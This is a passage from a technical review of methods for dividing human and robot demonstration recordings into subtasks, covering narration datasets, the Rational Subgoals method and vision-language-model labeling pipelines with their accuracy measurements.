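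The saving in labor seems real, but the result is only weak evidence of how the operator divided the task. All 100 recordings have the same number of subtasks, and the correction tool displays a fixed list of subtasks for each task. If the operator sometimes thought of carrying and stacking a crate as one step, the final labels wouldn't show it. The motion events also helped set the boundaries, so agreement between the labels and the motion wouldn't be independent evidence for either.

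Chen and colleagues also trained the same robot policy with and without the subtask labels. In 20 attempts at each of three tasks, the policy succeeded 17, 13 and 10 times with the labels and 17, 12 and 8 times without them. They conclude that the benefit is not established.

Speaking may change how people do a task, as thinking aloud sometimes did for Russo and colleagues' students. An operator who has to name a subtask every few seconds might start to pause between subtasks. A method that looks for pauses would find boundaries where she spoke, and its agreement with her narration would come from the recording procedure. Chen and colleagues didn't compare narrated demonstrations with silent ones. Doing so with the same operator would show whether narration adds pauses.

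### Narrating a recording afterwards

Damen, Doughty and colleagues (2020), in *The EPIC-KITCHENS Dataset*, avoided this problem by collecting the words later. Thirty-two people recorded their unscripted activity with a head-mounted camera whenever they entered their own kitchens, for at least three days in a row. Once they had finished all their recordings, they watched the videos and described their actions aloud. Damen and colleagues chose the participants as narrators because they had performed the actions themselves, and waited until afterwards so that the participants could cook undisturbed.

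The researchers say that the narrations reflect "true intention", but they told participants to narrate only with present-tense verbs and objects, as in "wash carrot". Participants could repeat the phrase if an action went on for a long time. This produced 39,596 phrases with an average of 2.8 words, or one every 4.9 seconds. Typical phrases are "open fridge" and "take milk". Each participant also summed up each video in one sentence, such as "prepare avocado and tomato salad". Most of the subgoals in a cook's plan would fall between these two levels, and the researchers didn't ask for them.

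#### Early, late and missing words

Four crowd workers then marked the start and end of each action, and Damen and colleagues compared these times with when the narrators spoke. About 57% of the phrases came during the action they described, 24% came after it and 18.5% came before it. Nearly a third (30.6%) fell within a different action's segment. Some of this is unavoidable because people do several things at once, and 24% of the segments overlap another one. Still, a system that took the time of each phrase as the time of the action would often attach the words to the wrong movement.

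Damen and colleagues attribute the late phrases to the time it takes to recognize and name an action, and suggest that the early ones come from narrators predicting their own actions. If so, some narrators were using what they remembered of their plans as well as what they saw. But a stranger who sees someone walk toward a fridge can also predict "open fridge". By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, the early phrases are evidence of self-knowledge only if strangers narrating the same videos anticipate actions less often.

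Participants also left out some actions. They mentioned opening things more often than closing them, which Damen and colleagues attribute to the narrator's attention having already moved to the next goal. If someone doesn't mention closing the fridge, perhaps she didn't think of closing it as a step, as she did fetching the milk. But she may also have had no time to say it before the next action. A system that reports every closed door will seem to find too many actions when scored against the narrations, so Damen and colleagues evaluate only on narrated actions.

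#### Asking how and why

In HD-EPIC, Perrett and colleagues asked nine participants to describe what they did, how they did it, and why. The participants paused the video at each action to describe it. Of the 59,454 descriptions, 16,004 (27%) include how the person did something and 11,540 (19%) include why.

One participant brushed a piece of onion skin off the chopping board to avoid eating it by accident. Another moved a stack of plates to the right hand to free the left hand for the tap. A third switched from a brush to a sponge because the brush wasn't getting the food off a pan. These explanations answer Anscombe's question "why?", and the reasons often wouldn't be clear from video alone. They are much better evidence about intentions than a description such as "open fridge", which only names the action.

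These explanations still have limits. The participants gave reasons only when they seemed relevant, so an action without a stated reason may have had one. They also spoke while watching themselves, so some of the reasons may be reconstructions. Most of the reasons in the published examples refer only to the next action or two. For example, someone who moves the plates to turn off the tap presumably also has a reason for turning off the tap.

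HD-EPIC uses recipes to annotate longer stretches of activity. Participants supplied the recipe for each dish, with any changes they had made. They also marked when they performed each step, which participants rarely do in such datasets. The 69 recipes average 6.6 steps.

The wording of a recipe affects what counts as a step. Perrett and colleagues pair each step with its "prep", meaning everything essential the person did to get ready for it. If the recipe says "chop tomato", the prep includes fetching and washing the tomato. If a recipe says to add chopped onions and stir, chopping the onions is prep. The same chopping can therefore be a step in one recipe and prep in another, even if both cooks think about it in the same way.

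The cooks also worked on several dishes at once, so the steps and preparation for one dish are often mixed with those for another. A recipe took 4 hours and 48 minutes on average, from the first preparation to the end. Dividing the video into consecutive stretches would cut such a recipe into many pieces, although the cook may have thought of them as parts of one step she kept returning to.

### Rules for people who watch

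When the words come from someone who only watches, the instructions have even more influence. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *METIS*, recorded about 10,000 demonstrations by people wearing motion-capture gloves. Annotators then divided each video into intervals according to these rules:

- the intervals follow the order of the task and cover the whole video, without gaps or overlaps;
- each description names an action, such as "grasp" or "pour", the hand that performs it and the target object, if there is one;
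- the last label is "End".

These rules fit the kitchen recording badly. The woman holds the mug with one hand and works the tap with the other, so an annotator has to decide which hand is active. If she stops to listen to her phone call, the annotator has to assign the pause to a step, since the rules allow no gaps. Annotators also have nowhere to record a purpose, so rinsing a mug out of habit gets the same label as rinsing it to clean it.

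The labeling rules make more sense given how the labels are used. When the METIS robot model detects that a subtask has ended, it writes a short description of the next one, which then guides its hand movements. Having one label for every moment and knowing which hand to move both help with this. The labels record what an observer can see, in a form chosen to suit the model.

A dataset can label people's intent without using any of their own words. *I See What You Want* (2026) sensibly separates an operator's current action from the larger "mission" it serves. But a language model, rather than the operators, labels which actions share a mission, using the task instruction, the first images and a list of actions.

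### Rational Subgoals

Words are especially useful to a learner if it can work out which part of a recording each word describes. *Learning Rational Subgoals from Demonstrations and Instructions* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that does this without any marked boundaries. The learner receives recordings of states and actions, each with a description such as "collect-wood then craft-boat then go-across-river". Initially it does not know what any of these terms mean. A description can also use "or" for alternatives and "and" for subgoals that can come in any order.

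For each term *g*, the method trains a neural network *G* that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the subgoal holds in a given state. After training, the network for "collect-wood" should output values near 1 when the agent has wood.

#### Scoring an action

The method assumes that demonstrators mostly choose efficient actions. It scores the rationality of action *a* in state *s*, for someone pursuing subgoal *g*, as

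Rat(*s*, *g*, *a*) = exp(−*α* *J*(*s*, *g*, *a*)) / Σₓ exp(−*α* *J*(*s*, *g*, *x*))

where the sum runs over all the available actions *x*. *J* is the cost of taking the action and then completing everything that remains in the description as cheaply as possible, which a search algorithm calculates. The number *α* sets how reliable the demonstrator is, as *β* does in Nakahashi and colleagues' planner.

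Nakahashi and colleagues' workers consider only the current subgoal, but *J* also covers later ones. Suppose the description is "mine gold, then craft a boat", and the player picks up wood for the boat on the way to the gold. A planner that planned only for the gold might treat picking up the wood as a mistake, but Luo and colleagues' method treats it as sensible. "Then" in a description means only that the first subgoal is completed before the second, so progress toward the two can overlap.

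#### Finding the cuts

The score for a whole recording adds up the logarithms of these rationality values. At each cut, where the demonstrator switches from subgoal *g* to the next subgoal *g*′, it also adds

log *G*(*s*, *g*) + log(1 − *G*(*s*, *g*′))

This is close to zero when the current subgoal holds and the next one doesn't yet, and strongly negative otherwise.

For example, suppose a corridor has a music player at the left end and a ball at the right end. A robot starts in the middle, goes left to the music player and then right to the ball, and the description is "turn-on-music then play-with-ball". Each step costs 1, *α* is 1, and the only choices are left and right. A step in the wrong direction adds 2 to the total cost, since the robot has to undo it, so a correct step has a rationality of 1/(1 + e^−2), or 0.88, and a wrong one has 0.12. If the cut comes two steps too early, the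 last two steps to the left count as steps toward the ball, and each gets 0.12 instead of 0.88. That alone makes the early cut about 55 times less probable than the correct one. The early cut also gets a penalty because the music isn't on yet.

Trying every set of cuts would take too long. A recording of 100 steps with six subgoals has about 71.5 million possible sets of five cuts. Dynamic programming avoids this by working backward from the end. Let *f*(*i*, *j*) be the best possible score for the rest of the recording if the demonstrator is pursuing subgoal *j* at step *i*. For a simple list of subgoals, it is the larger of two values:

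- log Rat(*s*ᵢ, *j*, *a*ᵢ) + *f*(*i* + 1, *j*), if she continues with subgoal *j*;
- the score of a cut at *s*ᵢ, plus *f*(*i*, *j* + 1), if she switches to the next one.

The method needs only one value for each pair of step and subgoal, or 600 in this example. It then adjusts the networks to raise the scores and repeats the process. The objective also rewards the networks for scoring a recording higher with its own description than with randomly chosen wrong ones.

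#### Results

Luo and colleagues tested the method in two simulated worlds. Crafting World is a grid in which an agent gathers materials and makes things from them, and Playroom is a room with six objects and some obstacles. Each training task had 400 demonstrations. The table shows how often each method completed combinations of subgoals it had seen in training and how often it completed new ones.

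| Method | Crafting World, seen | Crafting World, new | Playroom, seen | Playroom, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational Subgoals | 99.6% | 97.8% | 82.0% | 78.2% |
| Learning a reward function | 36.5% | 1.8% | 28.3% | 9.6% |
| Copying actions | 11.2% | 0.8% | 15.8% | 4.8% |
| Copying actions, with descriptions split into terms | 5.2% | 0.3% | 38.2% | 31.5% |

The lead is very large, but it isn't all due to better subgoals. Rational Subgoals also searches for a plan using a model of how the world responds to each action, which the methods that copy actions lack. The Playroom figures are also suspect, because Luo and colleagues report the same percentages, for both their own method and the best alternative, in a version of Crafting World that uses images. One of the two sets is probably a copying error.

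The learned subgoals also helped when the agent received only a final goal. The method counts how often one subgoal comes before another in the recordings and uses these counts to propose intermediate steps. On goals that needed four or five subgoals, it reached a 70% success rate after considering 4,311 possible situations, while a search without subgoals needed 19,220. Without the counts, the search did worse with subgoals than without them, apparently because it explored too many unreasonable sequences.

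#### What the description decides

The descriptions in these experiments are tasks that the researchers defined, not narration. The results measure whether tasks were completed, not where the cuts were made. But success on new combinations suggests that the networks learned what the terms mean, at least well enough for planning.

The description fixes the number of cuts in advance. Given enough recordings of people with mugs, the method would look for two cuts if the description were "carry, rinse, place" and one if it were "get it clean, leave it to dry". It cannot discover a subgoal that the description leaves out. It can therefore locate the demonstrator's reported plan in the recording if she supplied the description, but if an annotator supplied it, the method locates the annotator's division.

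The rationality score could also be used to check a report. Suppose someone says she went to get her keys and then left, but the recording shows her walking past the keys to the door and then coming back for them. Her actions would score poorly under her description, which might mean she forgot the keys or misremembered the order. The check would be weaker when different reports imply the same movements. For example, each step to the sink is equally rational whether someone wants the mug clean or wants it off the table.

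### Merging pieces that a language model proposes

A language model can supply the words when nobody has described the recordings. In *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference*, Fu and colleagues give a language model only the goal and the list of actions in words, without images. The model divides the actions into short pieces and labels each one. A learner can then merge the pieces but never split them.

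In one example, the goal is to put a microwaved slice of apple on a table. The recording has 44 actions, so it can be segmented in 2^43 ways, or about 9 trillion. The language model might cut it into 13 pieces with labels like "Navigate to kitchen step 1". Only the 12 boundaries between those pieces could then remain, which reduces the number of possible segmentations to 4,096.

The learner then selects which of the 12 boundaries to keep. It uses the whole recording and the labels to find skills that make the actions predictable and give a short description of the recording. The labels influence the skills but don't name them, so a skill may have no convenient name. At the same time, the learner trains a second model to choose skills using only past events, because a new task has no labels or future events to use. In BabyAI (a grid world) and ALFRED (a household simulation), agents with these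 skills learned new long tasks faster than agents with skills from the other methods tested.

The learner can remove a boundary that the language model adds and the demonstrator didn't have in mind, but it can never restore one of hers that the model misses. Limiting pieces to five actions makes misses less likely. But the labels describe what people usually do to reach such a goal, because the language model's only information about her is her list of actions.

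### Subgoal states that people supply

A person can point to the states that matter in a task instead of describing it. Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018) use this approach in *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The person gives one or two complete demonstrations and marks some subgoal states. The agent then tries to reach each subgoal in turn. If it needs too many steps, the person demonstrates only that part, and the agent learns from both the new demonstration and its own failure.

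Pan and colleagues tested the method on three grids and a simulation of parking a car. A person chose the subgoals, but a shortest-path algorithm produced the demonstrations. The agent generally needed less demonstration data than agents that received only complete demonstrations. Randomly chosen subgoals worked on the smallest grid, 12 by 12 tiles, but not on the next, 16 by 16. They suggest that random states on a small grid are sometimes close to the important ones. These results are good evidence that a person's choice of subgoals can help a learner.

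However, the choice may have little to do with what a demonstrator has in mind. Pan and colleagues define subgoals as states that practically every successful route passes through, such as a doorway between two rooms. People often go through doorways without thinking of them as steps. The definition also excludes the real subgoal of the walker who wants a key at (2,1), because other routes to her destination avoid that tile.

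The procedure doesn't depend on this definition. The walker could mark the tile that holds the key, and the agent would practice getting there, even though the detour lengthens some of its routes. Whenever the agent failed, she could show it that part again or tell it that the key no longer mattered.

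## Segmentation by vision-language models

Most robot recordings come with one instruction for the whole task and nothing about its steps. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAtom*, put the cost of having people mark and label the steps at about $100 per hour of video, or $2 million for 20,000 hours. In 2026 many robotics groups therefore gave the job to a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. Most of their pipelines go through the same stages:

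1. A program samples still frames from the recording, often one or two per second.
2. The model receives the frames, the task instruction (such as "put the cup into the drawer") and some rules about what counts as a step.
3. The model returns a list of segments, each with a start, an end and a short phrase.
4. A second pass corrects the boundaries, using extra frames or the robot's own record of its movements.
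5. The researchers train a robot policy on the labeled segments, so that it learns to follow "pick up the cup" as well as the full instruction.

Some methods split a recording into pieces before a vision-language model labels them. In *Grounded in Time* (2026), fixed rules split each recording by the robot's state, and a model then names the pieces and adjusts their boundaries. Yi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Critic in the Loop*, propose a cut wherever the path of the robot's hand bends sharply or its gripper opens or closes. The model picks a label for each piece from a prepared list, and neighboring pieces with the same label merge. Merging removes false cuts where an operator hesitated, but it would also remove a real cut if the operator deliberately did the same thing twice in a row.

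### Rules set before the video

The details of these pipelines matter because they determine how finely the model can divide a task.

*From Foundation to Application* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a robot model from July trained on about 60,000 hours of data. Its labeling model must give every segment one of 18 labels: 15 actions such as "pour" and "fold", plus "transit" for an empty hand on the move, "idle" and "other". Grasping, carrying and releasing an object count as a single subtask. A new subtask starts only when the object changes, the type of action changes, or a long pause marks a shift to a new subgoal. For the woman with the mug, the trip to the sink would be "move". None of the 15 actions covers rinsing, so it would presumably be "other". If she stopped to listen to her phone call, the pause might produce a boundary.

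*PDRVLA* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, October 2026) reports labels for about 1.88 million recordings. Some datasets came with labels, which were kept, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, produced the rest. The model sees one frame per second, or more for short recordings, in windows of at most 128 frames. Neighboring windows share 16 frames, and each shared frame takes its label from the window whose middle is closer. At one frame per second, a window covers at most about two minutes. If a cook leaves a sauce for ten minutes and comes back to it, the two stretches fall in different windows, and the model can't see that they belong together. A half-second grasp can also fall between two frames. Anything after the last predicted boundary gets the label "done".

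*MachEmbodied-U0* (2026), a September report from Li Auto, uses GPT-5.5 to annotate steps in three stages. The model first proposes steps from frames at moments when the robot's movement changes, together with frames at regular intervals. It then corrects the time of each proposed boundary using the surrounding frames and the robot's actions and state. It also marks the first frame in which the step's goal is visibly achieved. When a robot puts bread in a toaster, for example, the step begins with the first purposeful movement, succeeds when the slice visibly drops into the slot, and ends a dozen or so frames later, once the gripper has withdrawn. The final stage checks the order and consistency of the steps. An annotation that fails gets one automatic revision, and a person reviews it if problems remain.

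Marking success separately is an improvement, since Nakahashi and colleagues define the boundary by the moment someone achieves a subgoal, and most pipelines record only where the movement stops. But it works only for goals a camera can see being achieved. If someone opens a drawer to check whether a block is inside, no change in the drawer shows that she has finished checking.

For *ActMem*, Dong, Niu and colleagues (November 2026) recorded demonstrations of four tasks on a real robot and gave the labeling model a fixed list of phrases for each. In one task, the robot has to find a block in a cabinet without reopening drawers it has already inspected. The list includes "open the drawer", "pick up the block" and "close the drawer", but no phrase for looking inside, which is the reason for opening the drawer. In another task, the robot pulls tissues from a box, and the list only has phrases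 up to the third tissue. The program discards any phrase that isn't on the list, and the researchers spot-check the results by hand. The model receives at most 12 frames per recording. Two of the trained robot's successful tissue runs took 77 and 110 seconds, so if the demonstrations were similar in length, the frames were seven to ten seconds apart.

Wu et al. and Dong et al. fixed the level of detail directly. The other two groups limited it more loosely, through the sampling rate, window length or choice of candidate moments, but they also chose these before the model saw any recording.

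The effect is easy to see in the recording where a white mug goes onto a plate and a chocolate pudding goes beside it. Splitting the recording at grasps and releases gives four subtasks. Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues (2026) show their system's output for nearly the same task in *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data*. The first two rows of the table apply the other groups' published rules to the recording.

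| Whose rules | Division | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Move the mug; move the pudding | 2, plus "transit" for the empty hand |
| Wei and colleagues | Pick and place the mug; pick and place the pudding | 4 |
| Kuramshin and colleagues | Grasp, lift, move and place the mug; the same for the pudding | 8 |

All three correctly describe what the robot did. But the four-step division has three boundaries and the eight-step division has seven, so even if all three match boundaries in the eight-step division, the boundary F1 is only 0.6. The same word can also have different meanings, as Wu and colleagues use "move" for relocating an object, while Wei and colleagues reserve it for the robot's base rolling across the floor.

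Choosing a convention to suit the robot makes sense. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *RDD* that subtasks cut by rules of thumb can differ from the low-level policy's training data, which makes the robot perform worse.

### Accuracy against human labels

None of the four groups reports how accurate its labels are where it describes making them. Dong and colleagues checked some labels by hand but report no error rate. Such figures are still scarce, and groups more often report how well the resulting robot performs. However, two other groups published measurements in October 2026, and their tests included models that Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues had used for labeling.

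Wei and colleagues had experts review human annotations of 500 robot recordings, with 4,018 segments. They also used the robot videos in *WGO Bench*, a set of 100 recordings from Macrodata Labs in which people marked 743 subtasks. The table shows the edit score, which ignores timing, and F1 at an overlap of at least 70%, with and without requiring the correct label.

| Model | Order of steps (edit score) | Timing (F1) | Timing and label (F1) | Timing on WGO Bench (F1) |
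|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.4 | 28.0 | 21.4 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.8 | 24.4 | 16.1 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.6 | 20.1 | 10.9 | 24.3 |
| Wei and colleagues' own model (27B) | 76.8 | 43.2 | 33.8 | 49.2 |

Wang and colleagues generated their labels with Qwen3.8-27B. Their prompt and sampling differed, so 10.9 doesn't estimate the accuracy of their labels, but it does give a reason to measure it.

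A 70% overlap is a strict requirement. A two-second action fails if the model shifts it by more than about 0.35 seconds, and the models in this test received a frame only every half second. Before they received detailed rules, Moltisanti and colleagues' annotators marked segments that overlapped by just 0.63 on average, so many pairs of people would fail too. Wei and colleagues accept that some transitions have several reasonable boundaries, and they added a human review of 100 recordings. Reviewers counted a recording as correct only if every step had the right meaning and boundaries that matched the events. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best general model, passed on 46 recordings, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 39 and Qwen3.8-27B on 25. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may well do better.

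The same models also varied in level of detail with video length. For recordings with one to four marked steps, which average 13 seconds, four general models produced about 1.5 to 1.7 times as many segments as the annotators. For recordings with nine or more steps, which average 99 seconds, they produced only 0.5 to 0.65 times as many. Wei and colleagues suggest that long videos lose fine detail when the model compresses them, and that brief actions appear in too few sampled frames. A model could therefore split rinsing a mug into three steps in a short clip but include it in "wash the dishes" in a long one, even though the person did the same thing both times.

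#### Learning a laboratory's convention

In *YUBI-STAG*, Tateno, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3.6-27B, the model that produced Wu and colleagues' labels, with a version they had trained on their own laboratory's annotations. They tested both on 100 hand-annotated recordings of two-handed tasks, none of which appeared in the training data, and counted a predicted boundary as correct if it fell within half a second of a marked one.

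| What the model receives | Boundary F1, untrained | Boundary F1, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Video and task description | 14.9 | 77.9 |
| Video and the correct list of steps | 24.0 | 82.7 |

The untrained model got the number of steps exactly right in 3% of recordings and the trained one in 46%.

The untrained model's score of 14.9 is very low and may be no better than the score from cutting each video into equal parts. The recordings last about 43 seconds and contain about ten steps each, so if the boundaries are scattered evenly, evenly spaced cuts would fall within half a second of a marked boundary roughly 20% of the time.

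Part of the gain from training must come from learning the laboratory's convention, since an untrained model has no information about how finely these annotators divide a task. But the second row shows that this isn't the whole explanation, because the untrained model mistimed the steps even when it had the right ones in the right order. Its weakness was mostly in timing, which also fits the gap between edit and F1 scores in Wei and colleagues' test.

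For segments that matched in time, Tateno and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 judge whether the model's description referred to the same step as the human one. GPT-5.2 judged that the descriptions referred to the same step for 23.3% of the untrained model's segments and 64.2% of the trained model's.

Choghari, Sansone and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Large Scale Dense Video Captioning*, report a similar level of success at Scale, a company that sells labeled data. They tried dozens of ways to caption videos of hands manipulating objects, and 63.7% of the best configuration's output met reviewers' criteria. Giving the model the raw video worked worst. Collages of hand close-ups from before, during and after each moment worked much better, and elaborate prompting added little.

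### Invented and missing steps

Wei and colleagues sort labeling errors into types that include a missing action, an action that the video doesn't show, the wrong object and a misplaced boundary. They use a second model to look for such errors in the human annotations, and their instructions to it illustrate how a model can go wrong. They tell it not to infer a failed grasp because the gripper hovered briefly, not to conclude that someone put an object back because a similar one is still on the table, and not to delete a real step because the table looks empty. Human reviewers then accept or reject each suggestion.

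Yi and colleagues think that methods relying on images alone are highly prone to inventing things, because nothing ties their output to the physical movement. They therefore allow boundaries only at moments identified from the robot's movement. This should prevent a boundary in the middle of a smooth reach, but the segment's label can still be wrong.

Judging whether a step is finished may be especially hard for vision-language models. *World In Your Hands* (2025) reports tests of general models on videos of people working with their hands. The models predicted subtasks fairly well but were only slightly better than guessing at judging whether a subtask was complete. Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision, for example, scored 76.8 on predicting subtasks and 52.0 on judging completion. Li Auto's pipeline uses a newer model than these 2025 ones, but its success frames depend on the same ability to judge completion.

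A robot can learn the errors in its training labels. Tateno and colleagues trained a robot to pick up socks by color. It mainly confused red with orange and yellow, and blue with purple, and the generated labels had the same errors.

### The typical plan and the demonstrator's plan

A model trained on huge amounts of text and video can identify the usual purpose of an action, such as rinsing a mug to get it clean, which a threshold on hand speed cannot do. But its inferences may reflect what people usually do in the demonstrator's situation rather than what she was doing.

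Kuramshin and colleagues first give Gemini 2.5 Pro the instruction and the opening frame, and ask it for a plan. They then give it the video and its plan, and ask when each step occurs. They chose this order because asking for segments directly gave poor results. The plan adapts to the scene, so putting a bowl in a drawer takes an extra step if the drawer starts closed. But it can't reflect anything the demonstrator did, because the model writes it before seeing her move.

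The second prompt asks the model to describe what it sees, so the model could depart from the plan. But one of the prompt's worked examples shows an answer that follows the plan even though the plan appears to contradict the task. The task is to put a mug on the left plate, the plan has the robot move it to the right plate, and the sample answer repeats the plan's wording with times added. The task and the plan may describe the plates from different sides.

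*RoboChrono* (2026) provides more direct evidence that models rely on the usual sequence of steps. When the researchers removed the images from matched questions, five open-weight models became 22.1 percentage points worse at recognizing the robot's current action, but only 0.7 points worse at predicting its next one. The models therefore predicted the next step almost entirely from the words. Because robot tasks are repetitive, this may work well enough, but a model that guesses this way will miss when the demonstrator departed from the usual sequence. Such guessing could also partly explain the high edit scores in Wei and colleagues' test, since "pick, place" is a good guess for many short recordings even without seeing them.

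The best defense of these systems is that in robot datasets the typical plan is often the demonstrator's plan. Operators usually perform an assigned task many times in much the same way. If the instruction is "put the cup into the drawer", the operator almost certainly meant to do that, and probably opened the drawer for that reason. This defense seems right for the main steps of a laboratory task, but it is less convincing for people at home, who set their own goals.

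High average accuracy would not show that a model can infer what demonstrators intended. Suppose 95% of the people who carry a mug to the sink want it clean, 5% only want it off the table, and the videos look the same. A model that always answers "wash the mug" would be right 95% of the time but wrong about everyone in the second group. It would get the same score as a model that could read intentions 95% of the time.

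Unusual and mistaken demonstrations are therefore the informative cases, but labeling pipelines tend to obscure them. To save labor, Wei and colleagues copy boundaries from a few human-annotated recordings to others of the same task, which works only if everyone performs the same steps in the same order. They don't copy boundaries for tasks where demonstrators took different steps, such as one where some tipped the sweepings into a bin and others stopped after sweeping. They also let annotators mark a failed attempt or a correction as "Recover", but the released dataset labels these segments with the action performed, so the labels don't distinguish a slip from a deliberate step. Dong and colleagues' lists have no phrase for a mistake.

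The sweeping recordings would make a good test. Researchers could give a model the same instruction for both kinds of recording and check whether it lists "empty the dustpan" when nobody did. They could then repeat the test with only the instruction and the first frame. If the list of steps stays the same, the model is giving the usual steps for the task without using the rest of the recording. Researchers could also test how the model handles mistakes, using recordings in which someone drops an object, does the steps in an odd order or abandons one halfway.

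This would show whether a model reports the steps that happened, but not why the person took them. Some benchmarks do test whether intentions can be inferred from video. *WatchAct* (2026) requires a robot to infer a person's intent from a video of their actions and then act on it. *WAGIBench*, a 2025 benchmark from researchers at Meta, has vision-language models infer the goal of someone wearing smart glasses, and a language model scores the answers. Besides the video, the models can use audio, the wearer's digital records and a longer history, which could help them distinguish a wearer with an unusual reason from one with the usual reason. But the models only have to give a single goal, and a model could get it right while dividing the activity into steps that the wearer never had in mind.
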